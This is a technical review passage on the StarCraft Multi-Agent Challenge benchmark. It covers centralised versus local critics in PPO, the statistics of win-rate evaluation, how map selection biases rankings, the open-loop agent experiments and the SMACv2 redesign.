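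### Why the 2020 and 2021 papers disagree about the critic

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that global information made PPO much worse, but Yu and colleagues found that it helped slightly. The MAPPO figures for 2020 come from an early paper on the algorithm, which was anonymous at the time.

| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
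| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 |

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues replaced IPPO's local critics with critics that took the global state as input, and their version also did substantially worse than IPPO on several hard maps. The low scores of 2020 were therefore not just due to a fault in another group's code.

Yu and colleagues traced the disagreement to what the critic receives. SMAC's standard global state leaves out some information in the agent's own observation, such as its identity and the actions open to it. A critic that sees only the global state therefore gains some information and loses some. They compared several inputs:

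- The standard global state alone did poorly on the harder maps.
- All agents' observations joined together worked badly, especially on maps with many agents, because the input became very long.
- The global state plus the agent's own observation did well.
- The same combination with duplicate entries removed did best, and it is the MAPPO in the tables above.

This experiment changes only the input, so it is good evidence that the 2020 result came from one particular kind of centralised critic. With the duplicate entries left in, MAPPO averages 93% on the 14 launch maps, the same as IPPO. Removing them therefore raised the average by about as much as MAPPO's small lead over IPPO, whose critic sees no global information.

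It is less clear why the local features help. All agents share one reward, so the team's expected return is the same for each, and a network could in principle compute from the units' positions which enemies an agent can attack. The local features may simply make the expected return easier to learn.

A critic given only the state is also suspect on theoretical grounds, because its value estimates can be biased. Suppose one agent has just looked behind a door and another in the same place has not. The first can expect a higher return because it has more information, but the state of the world is the same, so the critic gives both the same value and the agent gets no credit for looking. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this bias can be arbitrarily large. A critic given both the state and the agents' histories avoids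 it, and Amato writes that such critics often perform best, citing the results of Yu and colleagues among others.

Lyu and colleagues also proved that a critic using all agents' histories and one using a single agent's history produce the same policy update on average. The centralised critic adds more random variation to the update, although its values may be easier to learn. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier analysis by four of the same researchers, described the choice as a trade-off between errors in the value estimates and variation in the updates, and predicted that neither kind of critic would always perform better.

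Sun and colleagues reached a similar result for PPO, finding that its independent and centralised objectives become equivalent once the critics have converged. IPPO and MAPPO performed about equally in their tests on 3s5z, 1c3s5z, 10m_vs_11m and bane_vs_bane. But Papoudakis and colleagues found large gaps on two of their five maps. MAPPO's average return was 17.8 to IPPO's 11.4 on MMM2, and 20.4 to 13.4 on 3s5z. The team had tuned each algorithm only on 3s5z and used those settings on all five maps. IPPO won 97% of its games on 3s5z in tests by Yu and colleagues, so its low return on that map in the Papoudakis tests probably reflects the settings.

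### Does SMAC need centralised training?

IPPO is independent only in its critic's input. The agents share one policy network, trained on the experience of all of them, so a marine benefits from situations that only its teammates have encountered. This counts as centralised training under Amato's broad definition. IPPO's 93% therefore does not show that the agents could have learned without central help.

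Yu and colleagues tested the effect of sharing by giving each MAPPO agent its own policy and critic networks. On the ten maps they tried, the average win rate fell from 95% to 64%. It barely changed on 2s3z and 1c3s5z but collapsed on several others:

| Map | Shared networks | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 100.0 | 82.2 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 37.8 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
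| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 11.4 |

Sharing networks therefore matters far more on these maps than giving the critic global information. On 6h_vs_8z, separate networks lower MAPPO's score by 77 points, while a local critic lowers IPPO's by only four. The experiment doesn't rule out success with separate networks, because each one learns from only one agent's share of the data, and longer training might partly make up for that. A direct test of the claim about independence would train IPPO with separate networks for much longer.

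The shared reward is another form of central help. A marine is rewarded for damage that teammates inflict far outside its sight range, and it could not compute this reward from its own observations. The training setup has to add up the whole team's damage and send the total to every learner at each step. A shared reward is part of the definition of a Dec-POMDP, so every algorithm tested on SMAC receives one, including IQL.

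The map 27m_vs_30m shows that global information can also matter. IPPO won 69.5% of its games there, while MAPPO won 93.8%. More training did not close the gap, as IPPO had already reached 73.4% in shorter runs. With 26 teammates and 30 enemies spread over the map, one marine's surroundings are probably a poor guide to how the battle is going, so a local critic has difficulty predicting the return. However, this is only one map, and Yu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

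Even there, the gap arises during training. MAPPO's marines win 94% of their test games without access to the global information. On corridor and 6h_vs_8z, the policies that Yu and colleagues chose also had no memory, and they won 100% and 88% of their games using only the current observation.

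## A review of 75 papers and what a 32-game win rate can show

Conflicting results like those on PPO's critic are common in this field. For *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues collected 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) accepted by conferences and journals between 2016 and April 2022. They recorded by hand the algorithms, maps, evaluation methods and scores reported in each paper.

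SMAC appears in 37 of the 75 papers, more than any other benchmark, and 13 papers use no other benchmark. The second most common, a set of simpler tasks called the multi-agent particle environment, appears in 33. QMIX is the most frequently tested algorithm, appearing in 35 papers.

Gorsane and colleagues plotted the best win rate that any algorithm had reached in each year on the 14 most popular SMAC maps. By 2021 most of these rates were at or close to 100%, and a few were still around 80 to 90%. At least one of the remaining maps has been solved since then. Tuned QMIX and MAPPO had both reached only about 90% on 5m_vs_6m, but *pymarl3*, the code for a paper presented at ICLR in 2023, lists 100% there. Its algorithm is a version of QMIX in which reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs.

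Gorsane and colleagues ask how far researchers have overfitted to SMAC by tuning their algorithms to its maps at the expense of other tasks. High win rates alone can't show overfitting, because an algorithm that was good at cooperation in general would also win nearly every game.

### QMIX's many scores on MMM2

Gorsane and colleagues found that QMIX's reported win rates on several maps were "wildly different" from paper to paper, so the published scores are not comparable. They looked more closely at MMM2, where differences in game version and training length explained part of the spread. Some of it remained among papers that matched on both and on every other reported detail. They conclude that unreported details also affect the scores.

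Many papers show their results only as curves, so Gorsane and colleagues read the final values off the plots, with an error of up to 5%. Small differences in their data may therefore be reading errors, but the reported win rates for standard QMIX on MMM2 differ by much more. QMIX won 38% of its games in *QSIM*, 69% in the 2019 experiments of Samvelyan and colleagues, 87.5% in the tests by Yu and colleagues, and 98% in those by Hu and colleagues before they tuned it. A new method that won 80% would seem much better than QMIX if compared with the first two figures, but worse if compared with the other two.

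Readers often can't tell why such figures differ, because the papers leave out too much.

| Detail | Papers that report it, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Length of training | 65 |
| Number of training runs | 53 |
| Some measure of spread, such as a standard deviation | 49 |
| Number of games per test | 26 |
| How often tests take place | 20 |
| A statistical test of the results | 1 |

### Old and new versions of StarCraft II

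The game version is one cause researchers can control, and research groups have responded differently to WhiRL's warning about comparing versions 4.6.2 and 4.10.

*Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022), which proposes a way to make QMIX and similar methods learn from fewer games, stayed with version 4.6.2. It calls this the "difficult version" and explains that the maps' difficulty classes come from it. It predicts that the ranking of algorithms would not change much on 4.10, but offers no experiment to support this.

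*RiskQ* (2023) did run such a check for its own method, on one map. Its main experiments used the older version, to match earlier papers. It then repeated MMM2 on version 4.10, with tuned QMIX among the competitors, and its method still did well. The method's results are therefore less likely to depend on the old version, but one map is weak evidence about whether rankings carry over in general.

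The safest solution is to rerun every competing algorithm on the same game version. A researcher who copies QMIX's score from an older paper can't separate the effect of a new method from that of a new game version.

### How six maps erase QMIX's lead

The choice of maps can change a ranking even when all the scores come from the same experiment. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the individual runs that Samvelyan and colleagues had published for the 14 launch maps. QMIX outperformed VDN across all 14, as in the original paper. They then kept only six maps, a common number in the literature: the Easy map 2s_vs_1sc, the Hard maps 5m_vs_6m, bane_vs_bane and 3s_vs_5z, and the Super Hard maps corridor and 6h_vs_8z. On these six, QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

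The published win rates lead to the same conclusion.

| Algorithm | Average over 14 maps | Average over the six maps |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 65 | 58 |
| VDN | 53 | 59 |
| IQL | 31 | 49 |
| COMA | 18 | 27 |

The six maps leave out MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg, which account for nearly all of QMIX's lead. IQL also compares much better on the six maps, mainly because bane_vs_bane, where it beat the other two value-based methods, counts for a sixth of the average instead of a fourteenth.

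A random choice of maps would seldom produce such a set. There are 600 ways to choose two Easy, two Hard and two Super Hard maps from the 14. (The six maps above are not among them, because three are Hard and only one is Easy.) According to the 2019 win rates, VDN has the higher average in 33 of the 600 sets (5.5%). In 90 sets (15%), all three of QMIX's best maps are missing, and its lead is at most about three points. The main danger is therefore that researchers choose their maps after seeing the results, or choose maps they already know suit their kind of algorithm.

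Researchers have plenty of freedom in choosing maps. The 37 SMAC papers used 39 maps between them, although the official repository holds only 23. Half of the 39 appeared in only one or two papers, mostly without a stated reason. Some maps clearly favour certain methods. For example, an independent actor-critic algorithm, which like IPPO trains each agent's policy with a local critic, did well on corridor and badly on MMM2.

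### How many games it takes to tell two methods apart

A test of 32 games can produce only 33 different win rates, about 3.1 points apart. The highest are 100%, 96.9% and 93.8%. Even a perfect score leaves a lot of uncertainty, because a team whose true win rate is 91% has about a 5% chance of winning 32 games in a row.

Suppose two trained teams have true win rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and all games are independent. The standard formula for the number of games each team must play to reveal the difference is

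$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. The constant 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that two equally good teams would appear to differ in only 5% of such comparisons. The constant 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

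| True win rates | Games per team | Tests of 32 games |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 3 |
| 97% and 99% | about 770 | 24 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 | 306 |

Separating 97% from 99% takes about eight times as many games as separating 50% from 70%. The last row shows that a two-point gap is easier to detect near 100% than in the middle of the range, because results vary less when a team wins almost every time. But a saturated map leaves only small gaps to detect. If the older of two methods already wins 97% of its games, a better one can gain at most three points.

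### Reporting the best of 25 tests

Published scores near 100% also tend to be too high because of how researchers choose which test to report. Under the 2019 procedure, they report the best of the 25 medians from the last 250,000 steps of training.

Take an algorithm whose teams truly win 95% of their games throughout this period. The chance that one team wins all 32 games of a test is

$$q = 0.95^{32} \approx 0.194$$

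The median of five runs is 100% if at least three of the five teams have a perfect test:

$$m = 10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5 \approx 0.053$$

Any single median is therefore unlikely to be 100%, but the probability that at least one of the 25 medians is 100% equals $1-(1-m)^{25}$, or about 75%. In nearly all other cases the reported score is 96.9%, so the algorithm almost never gets a score as low as its true win rate.

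Yu and colleagues largely avoided this bias by using the median of each run's last ten tests instead of the best result. The table shows how often each rule would give a 100% win rate.

| True win rate | Best of 25 medians, five runs | Median of the last ten tests, six runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | almost never |
| 93% | 18% | almost never |
| 95% | 75% | almost never |
| 97% | over 99.9% | 0.4% |
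| 99% | almost always | 98% |

These figures assume that all games are independent and that the true win rate is the same in every run and at every test. But a team's strength changes during training, so the best test may also come when the team is unusually strong, which would increase the bias. Games on a SMAC map may also be correlated, since the units always start in the same places. If so, 32 games contain less information than 32 independent ones.

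Hu and colleagues also report best medians. Their tuned QMIX scored 100% on 12 of 15 maps, but its true win rate on some of those 12 could well be 95% or 97%. MAPPO's results are better evidence that the maps are saturated. It scored 100% on 14 of the 23 maps under the stricter rule, and a team is unlikely to score 100% on a map under that rule unless it wins about 98% or more of its games there.

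### Differences between runs

The calculations so far compare trained teams, but researchers want to compare algorithms, and the same algorithm produces teams of different strength in different training runs. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty this causes only by adding more runs, not by playing more test games with the same teams.

On 10m_vs_11m, for example, Yu and colleagues reported 96.9% for MAPPO and 93.0% for IPPO, with standard deviations between runs of 4.8 and 7.4 points. If the true averages differ by the same 3.9 points and the runs really vary this much, the number of runs needed for each algorithm, at the same significance and power as before, is roughly

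$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(4.8^2+7.4^2)}{3.9^2} \approx 40$$

Yu and colleagues had six runs. Settling a difference of four points on a single map would take 80 runs, or 640 to 1,280 hours on one graphics card at the 8 to 16 hours per run that Samvelyan and colleagues reported in 2019. That is more time than the 2019 experiments needed to test one algorithm on all 14 maps. Few groups would think the result worth that much computing time, so many small differences on SMAC will probably never be resolved.

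### Which remedies help near 100%

Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard protocol, partly based on tools Agarwal and others developed for single-agent research. They recommend ten runs per map instead of five, and a separate final test. Some parts of the protocol are much more useful than others on a saturated benchmark.

The final test is the most useful of them. The researchers save the best policy from each run and let it play 320 new games. These games have no influence on which policy they choose, so a lucky streak during training does not inflate the score. A team with a true win rate of 95% would score 95% on average, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Ten runs give 3,200 games per map, far more than the 770 needed to separate 97% from 99%, though differences between runs remain. The final test also takes little extra computation. A run of 2 million steps already includes 200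 tests of 32 games, or 6,400 games, so 320 more increase the number of test games by only 5%.

For averages over several maps, the protocol recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and maps, discards the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. A few outliers then have little effect, and the result varies less than a median would. But on a saturated benchmark, the discarded lowest quarter tends to contain the scores from maps where the algorithms still perform differently.

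The scores that Hu and colleagues obtained with general settings on nine maps show the effect. QMIX averages 94.3% and VDN 90.4%, a gap of about four points that comes mostly from 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Removing the two highest and two lowest scores of each algorithm, roughly a quarter at each end, raises the averages to 98.0% and 96.8%. The gap shrinks to about one point because both algorithms' scores on 3s5z_vs_3s6z are among those removed. (A proper interquartile mean would use individual runs, but these would behave similarly.)

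The protocol also calls for bootstrap confidence intervals. To compute one, a program repeatedly draws a new set of runs from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and averages each set. The interval covers the middle 95% of these averages. This works well when runs differ, as they do for MAPPO's 84% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, which has a standard deviation of 34 points. But if every observed run scored 100%, every new set does too, and the interval has no width, even though five such runs of 32 games are still compatible with a true win rate of about 98%.

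One part of the protocol can make matters worse by rescaling the returns on each map so that the worst algorithm gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose three algorithms earn average returns of 19.8, 19.9 and 20.0 on an easy map. Their rescaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, which look like large differences and count as much as real differences on a hard map. Win rates already lie between 0 and 1, so Gorsane and colleagues do not rescale measures of that kind in their own demonstration on a train-routing task.

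Gorsane and colleagues want the designers of each benchmark to specify a minimum set of maps that everyone must use. This would prevent the kind of map selection that erased QMIX's lead, but it would not give strong algorithms more room to improve. If the set were the 14 launch maps, these algorithms would still tie on most of them. The advice to use more than one benchmark, and to prefer tasks that test whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations, is therefore more relevant to saturation.

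A smaller training budget would restore some differences between algorithms. The protocol's default is 2 million steps for methods that learn from stored games, such as QMIX, and 20 million for those that need fresh games, such as PPO. In *QSIM*, 2 million steps were too few for standard QMIX to master 10m_vs_11m. But a ranking under such a limit would measure how fast the algorithms learn rather than how well they eventually play.

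### Return as a second measure

Gorsane and colleagues recommend reporting the return as well as the win rate, and the two can give different results. On maps from SMACv2, the later version of the benchmark, Tao and colleagues found that their method earned a slightly higher return than QMIX but won about as many games. They argue that the return is the better measure in such cases because the algorithms are trained to maximise it.

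This is a fair argument for comparing learning algorithms, but a weaker one for judging how well the agents fight, since they also earn reward for damage in battles they lose. On the original maps, the return is also little better than the win rate at separating the strongest teams. The default reward ignores the units a team loses, so two teams that always win on 5m_vs_6m have the same return before discounting.

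### What changed after the review

*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the review with 29 papers from April to December 2022. It used the same selection standards, and four of the researchers had worked on the first review. The proposed protocol appeared in September 2022, probably too late to influence most of these papers, so the update is better evidence of how persistent the problems were than of whether the protocol worked.

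QMIX's scores still varied widely between papers. The spread had clearly narrowed only on easy maps such as 8m, where newer algorithms win nearly every game. Scores that are all close to 100% can't differ much, so the spread on these maps would have narrowed even if test procedures had not improved. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and papers reported measures of spread no more often than before.

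Singh and colleagues found that researchers were using fewer Easy maps. This saves computing time and puts more weight on maps where algorithms still differ, but each group still chose its own maps. In 2026, *QSIM* used its own set of eight maps, including 2s3z, where QMIX had already scored 99% in 2019.

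## Agents that see only the clock still win many maps

Better test procedures make a win rate more precise, but they don't show whether the agents had to observe the battle to win. In work first released in 2022 and published in 2023, Ellis and colleagues tested this by training agents that receive only the time step and the identity of the unit they control. On several maps, these agents won as often as normal ones. Researchers call such policies open-loop, as opposed to closed-loop policies, which act on what the agent observes.

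### Why replaying a recording can be optimal

Suppose a battle always starts in the same state, and the same actions in a given state always lead to the same next state. Each sequence of joint actions then has one fixed return. In each battle, a team that reacts to its observations plays one of these sequences, so its average return is a weighted average of their returns. Replaying the best sequence therefore does at least as well as reacting to observations, and to replay it, each agent needs to know only the current step and which unit it controls.

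In a small example, two marines face enemies X and Y, which have 18 and 6 hit points and for simplicity neither move nor shoot. Each shot removes 6 hit points, and the marines win if they kill both enemies within two volleys. They need all four of their shots, three for X and one for Y, and this recording wins every time:

| Volley | Marine 1 shoots at | Marine 2 shoots at | X has left | Y has left |
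|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | X | Y | 0 | 0 |

If a coin toss before each game decides which enemy has 18 hit points, the recording wins only half the games. When Y has 18, the first volley kills X and wastes a shot, and Y survives with 12 hit points. No other recording does better, because winning takes three shots at X in one case and three at Y in the other. Marines who can see the enemies' health still win every game by both shooting at the healthier enemy first, then at one enemy each.

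If a biased coin makes X the healthier enemy in 95% of games, the recording wins 95% of all games. A game with a high open-loop win rate may therefore still contain chance, but chance seldom changes what the agents should do.

*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) introduced MessySMAC, a variant of the benchmark with noisy observations and random starts, partly because open-loop control might be enough for the original maps. Of these two changes, only the random starts can make a recorded sequence of actions fail, since a team replaying one ignores its observations.

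Research on single agents had the same problem with Atari games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) cites earlier work in which agents reached state-of-the-art scores by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the state of the game. The paper proposes "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This was enough to distinguish a memorising agent called the Brute from agents that had learned to react.

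The armies and starting positions on a SMAC map never change, and the enemies follow a single order from the start. But *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), the paper that introduced COMA, described StarCraft as having "stochastic dynamics", so theory alone isn't enough to determine whether replaying recorded actions would win on SMAC.

### Training with the observations removed

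Ellis and colleagues trained two versions each of MAPPO and QMIX. The closed-loop agents received their usual observations plus the time step, and the open-loop agents received only the time step and their identity. Both versions still used the full game state during training, in MAPPO's critic and in QMIX's mixing network. Each result comes from three runs of up to 10 million steps. The researchers used open-loop QMIX only for maps that open-loop MAPPO had not fully solved.

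| Result of the open-loop agents | Maps |
|---|---|
| As good as normal agents | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| Good with QMIX, although MAPPO learned nothing | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Many wins, but mostly far fewer than normal agents | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m, MMM2 |
| No good policy | corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z |

Ellis and colleagues published these win rates as training curves without a table, so the size of each gap is approximate. They write that open-loop MAPPO achieves "high win rates" on 27m_vs_30m, which is generous, since the plot's scale for that map ends below 60% and the open-loop agents were well behind the normal ones. The MAPPO curves in the supplement show training games, in which agents still choose actions partly at random, so the same teams would probably win somewhat more often in tests.

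Normal MAPPO agents also won fewer than 60% of games on 27m_vs_30m, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported a win rate of 93.8%. Ellis and colleagues did not adopt the changes that Yu's group had made to the observations and the critic's input. A better-tuned MAPPO might have gained more from its observations, so the comparison probably understates how much observations help on this map.

The success on 2c_vs_64zg is the most surprising. QMIX agents did well there with almost no information, while the 2019 focus-fire rule never won despite having more information than any agent. The main difficulty of this map therefore seems to be finding a good sequence of actions for the two colossi, much more than keeping track of the 64 zerglings.

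Open-loop agents failed on four maps: 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and corridor. The first three are also the only maps where QMIX, tuned for each map, won less than 100% of its games. It won every game on corridor. So the maps that best separate strong algorithms are mostly ones where agents that saw only the clock failed.

### Two ways to read the failures

The four failures may have occurred because the battles vary too much for any fixed sequence of actions to work, or because a winning sequence exists but the agents did not find it. Agents do sometimes miss one that exists, since on 2c_vs_64zg QMIX learned a good policy from the clock while MAPPO learned nothing.

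Learning is harder for an agent without observations. A normal agent can learn that shooting a badly wounded enemy earns reward and apply this whenever it sees one. An open-loop agent has to learn what to do at each time step, while its teammates' random exploration keeps changing the situation it will face at that step. The problem should be worst in long battles, such as those on corridor.

There is also less evidence for the failures than for the successes. The supplement shows open-loop curves for 12 maps, but of the four failures, only 3s5z_vs_3s6z appears with QMIX. Corridor and 5m_vs_6m appear only with MAPPO, and 6h_vs_8z does not appear at all. Because the two algorithms performed so differently on 2c_vs_64zg, MAPPO's failure on corridor does not establish that every open-loop agent would fail there.

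A more direct test, based on the theoretical argument, would be to record a normal team's actions in a game it won on corridor and replay them many times. If the replayed actions usually won the game, the open-loop agents would have failed because they didn't learn a sequence that works. Small random differences between battles would be the more likely cause if the replays usually lost.

### The list of available actions

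Both versions of the agents in this experiment had access to SMAC's list of available actions, which shows which living enemies are within attack range, so they were not strictly open-loop.

This can turn a fixed ranking of actions into a policy that reacts to enemies. Suppose an agent's network always ranks attacking enemy 1 first, attacking enemy 2 second and so on, with moving east after all the attacks. The agent walks east until an enemy comes into range. It shoots enemy 1 until that enemy dies, then switches to enemy 2. If its teammates have the same ranking, they focus their fire and switch targets when an enemy dies, even though their networks receive only the clock and the agents' identities.

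Ellis and colleagues did not measure how much this helped on the original maps. On their redesigned maps with random armies and starting positions, agents trained the same way did not learn a good policy, so the list isn't enough when the start varies. The results on the original maps still show that an agent can win with very little information, but are weaker evidence that it could win with none.

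### Predicting the team's value with the features hidden

The second experiment tested whether a program could predict QMIX's estimate of the team's value from the time step alone. If so, the battle must unfold in much the same way every time.

For each map, Ellis and colleagues took three QMIX teams trained with the tuned settings of Hu and colleagues. Each team played 8,192 games to train a predictor and 4,096 to check it. The predictor, a new network with the same design as QMIX, learned to reproduce the trained network's values from the recorded training games. The researchers then repeated the training with some features set to zero in both the agents' observations and the global state. When they hid all the features, the predictor had essentially only the time step to use.

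They measured the error as a share of the average value $\bar Q$:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{1}{\bar Q}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat Q_i - Q_i\right)^2}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the trained network's value in one of $N$ situations and $\hat Q_i$ is the prediction. The error with nothing hidden is a baseline, because even a predictor with all the information does not reproduce the values perfectly. These are the figures from the supplement:

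| Map | Average value | Error with nothing hidden | Error with everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 8.1 | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 9.6 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 12.3 | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7.7 | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| corridor | 7.0 | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| MMM2 | 9.4 | 3.8% | 8% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 7.0 | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 7.5 | 5.2% | 12% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 8.1 | 14% | 21% |

The paper's introduction reports that these errors are below 10% on all but two maps, and its body reports that they are below 0.12 on all but one. Both are correct, because the two maps above 10% are 5m_vs_6m and 6h_vs_8z, and the unrounded error on 6h_vs_8z is about 11.6%, just under 0.12.

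### How much a small prediction error means

A predictor given only the time step can at best output the average value for that step. If its error is small, the trained team's value at a given step, such as step 20, varies little from game to game. This is good evidence that well-trained teams fight much the same battle each time.

Ellis and colleagues conclude that the observation features "do not really inform" the value, because the error with everything hidden is not much higher than the baseline. Their own figures don't fit this conclusion well. Hiding everything multiplies the error by about 1.4 on 27m_vs_30m, roughly doubles it on corridor, MMM2 and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and quadruples it on 2c_vs_64zg.

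Dividing by the average value also makes errors on maps with large armies look small. On 5m_vs_6m, the error with everything hidden is 1.71 in units of reward, and a marine's shot earns about 0.23. On 27m_vs_30m, the error is 0.49 and a shot earns about 0.065, because SMAC scales the rewards to the size of the enemy army. Both errors equal the reward from about seven and a half shots, although the relative error is 21% on the first map and 5% on the second. An agent choosing between two targets often has to detect a difference of a single shot, so a predictor with either error could not guide that choice.

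The two experiments also give conflicting results on some maps. On corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the time step predicts the team's value to within 9%, yet the open-loop agents learned no good policy. In the first version of their paper, Ellis and colleagues took this as a sign that even on these harder maps, the learned policies need not generalise well. But a value can also be predictable because the agents keep reacting to what they observe. A driver who stays in lane is in almost the same place after ten seconds on every trip, but would crash with closed eyes. The prediction test measures how much successful battles vary, not whether the agents need their observations to succeed.

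Hiding one group of features at a time reveals more about particular maps. On 2c_vs_64zg, hiding only the enemies' health raises the error from 1.8% to 5.5%, compared with 7.2% when everything is hidden. Hiding everything about the teammates barely changes the error. On 5m_vs_6m, enemy health also matters, as does the distance to the enemies early in the battle. This is plausible because a few wasted shots can decide the game on that map. On most maps, however, hiding most single features makes little difference.

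Some features are also substitutes for each other. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, hiding either the teammates' last actions or all other information about them barely raises the predictor's error, but hiding both raises it from 4.1% to 7.6%. The predictor can infer much of a teammate's situation from that teammate's last action, and vice versa.

### When hidden information matters

Agents on SMAC can't see the whole map, so the benchmark is partially observable by definition. Ellis and colleagues argue that this hides very little that matters. They call partial observability meaningful only if one agent observes something that

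- is relevant to what another agent should do now or later,
- is unknown to that other agent, and
- cannot be inferred from what the other agent observes.

The definition excludes information that an agent can work out alone and information that nobody on the team can discover. The hidden weapon cooldown on 3s_vs_5z, for example, does not count, because a stalker can keep track of it without its teammates. The two rescuers with private signals meet the definition, because each would choose better with the other's signal but cannot deduce it.

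Randomness is necessary for meaningful partial observability, since agents in a fully predictable battle can ignore their observations, but it isn't sufficient. In the coin toss example, both marines see the enemies' health, so neither knows anything that the other needs. The team could win every game even if marine 2 were blind. Marine 2 would always shoot at X and then at Y, while marine 1 would shoot twice at the healthier enemy. Marine 2 doesn't need to know which enemy is healthier, because its best actions are the same either way.

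On the original maps, the sight range lets an agent see little that its teammates cannot. Agents see three squares further than they can attack, so two teammates at most three squares apart can both see every enemy that either can attack. Agents tend to learn to group up, and as Ellis and colleagues note, this resolves the partial observability. Anything still hidden is mostly far away and seldom affects the next few actions.

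This argument is weaker for large or divided armies. The marines on 27m_vs_30m can't all stand within three squares of each other, and agents have different views when their team splits up. Ellis and colleagues based their claim on the wide field of view, but did not count how often an agent on the original maps sees something that a teammate needs.

Two other results suggest how much hidden information can matter. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, which predates SMAC, reports win rates for a scripted rule in StarCraft battles with five marines on each side. The rule won 98% of its games with a full view and 66% when each unit had a narrow field of view. The narrower setting also removed some of the game's automatic movement, so the loss of sight may not explain the entire drop.

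On SMAC, *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents that act only on their current observation and solved every map tested, except possibly 3s_vs_5z. Adding a few earlier observations made little difference on most maps, but it sped up learning on corridor, where the learned strategy required a group of units to hide and wait, which is probably easier with some memory. If agents needed to infer what their teammates had seen, past observations should probably help more often, but a later test on more maps did find greater benefits from memory.

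Meaningful partial observability is also what makes a Dec-POMDP so hard in theory, as in the grid-tiling task of Bernstein and colleagues. A map where all agents see roughly the same things lacks this difficulty, however many units it has, so high win rates on SMAC are little evidence that an algorithm could handle a task like grid tiling.

### Learning to coordinate and adapting to what is seen

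A memorised sequence can still be coordinated. To win 2s3z seeing only the clock, five units have to attack the right enemies at the right times. A living unit on this map has up to ten actions, so the team has up to 100,000 joint actions per step, and a battle of 40 steps has up to $10^{200}$ possible sequences. The agents have to find a winning sequence from a single shared reward. Value factorisation addresses this problem, and agents that solve it have learned to coordinate.

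On 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, agents can reach a normal win rate almost without adapting their actions to the course of the battle, so a score near 100% on these maps is not evidence that an algorithm has learned to adapt. The four maps are still a fair way to compare how quickly and reliably algorithms find a joint plan, as long as the algorithms' scores differ.

Ellis and colleagues overstate their case when they write that on the "vast majority" of SMAC maps, randomness is untested or not part of the challenge. Normal agents did clearly better than open-loop agents on at least six of the maps the paper discusses: 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m and the four where the open-loop agents failed. On those maps, observations helped the agents win, or at least learn how to win. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that many maps require little adaptation and a few require almost none.

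The experiments also don't show that normal agents memorise. An agent with observations may learn to track the enemies' health and distance even on a map where the clock would be enough, and it may then cope well with a changed start. To find out, researchers would have to train a team on the original 2s3z, change its units' starting positions, and see whether it still wins.

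## Redesigned versions with random teams, hidden enemies and new opponents

Since 2022, several groups have built versions of SMAC that change the fixed armies, starting positions or enemy orders of the original maps, and most of them tested familiar algorithms on the new versions. Win rates fell on most of the new maps, but this doesn't by itself show that the maps test anything new, because adding three enemy marines would also lower win rates. Comparing agents that differ in only one respect gives better evidence. For example, if agents often win when they can observe the battle, but otherwise identical agents that observe only the time step never win, then the map requires observation.

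### How SMACv2 varies the battles

Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 so that no fixed sequence of actions could win. They made three changes:

- **Random teams.** The environment draws each unit's type before every game. Each race has two common types with a probability of 45% each, and a special type with 10%: the colossus for the Protoss, the medivac for the Terrans and the baneling for the Zerg. Both sides get the same types, apart from any extra enemies.
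- **Random starting positions.** In "reflect" games, the team's units start scattered over one side of the map, with the enemies at the mirrored positions. In "surround" games, the team starts in the centre and the enemies stand along the four diagonals.
- **True ranges.** SMACv2 replaces the uniform sight and attack ranges with the game's own values for each type, with a minimum attack range of two.

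The special types are rare because, when many banelings were in play, agents learned to spread out and hide in the corners, a strategy that could win if the enemy banelings exploded.

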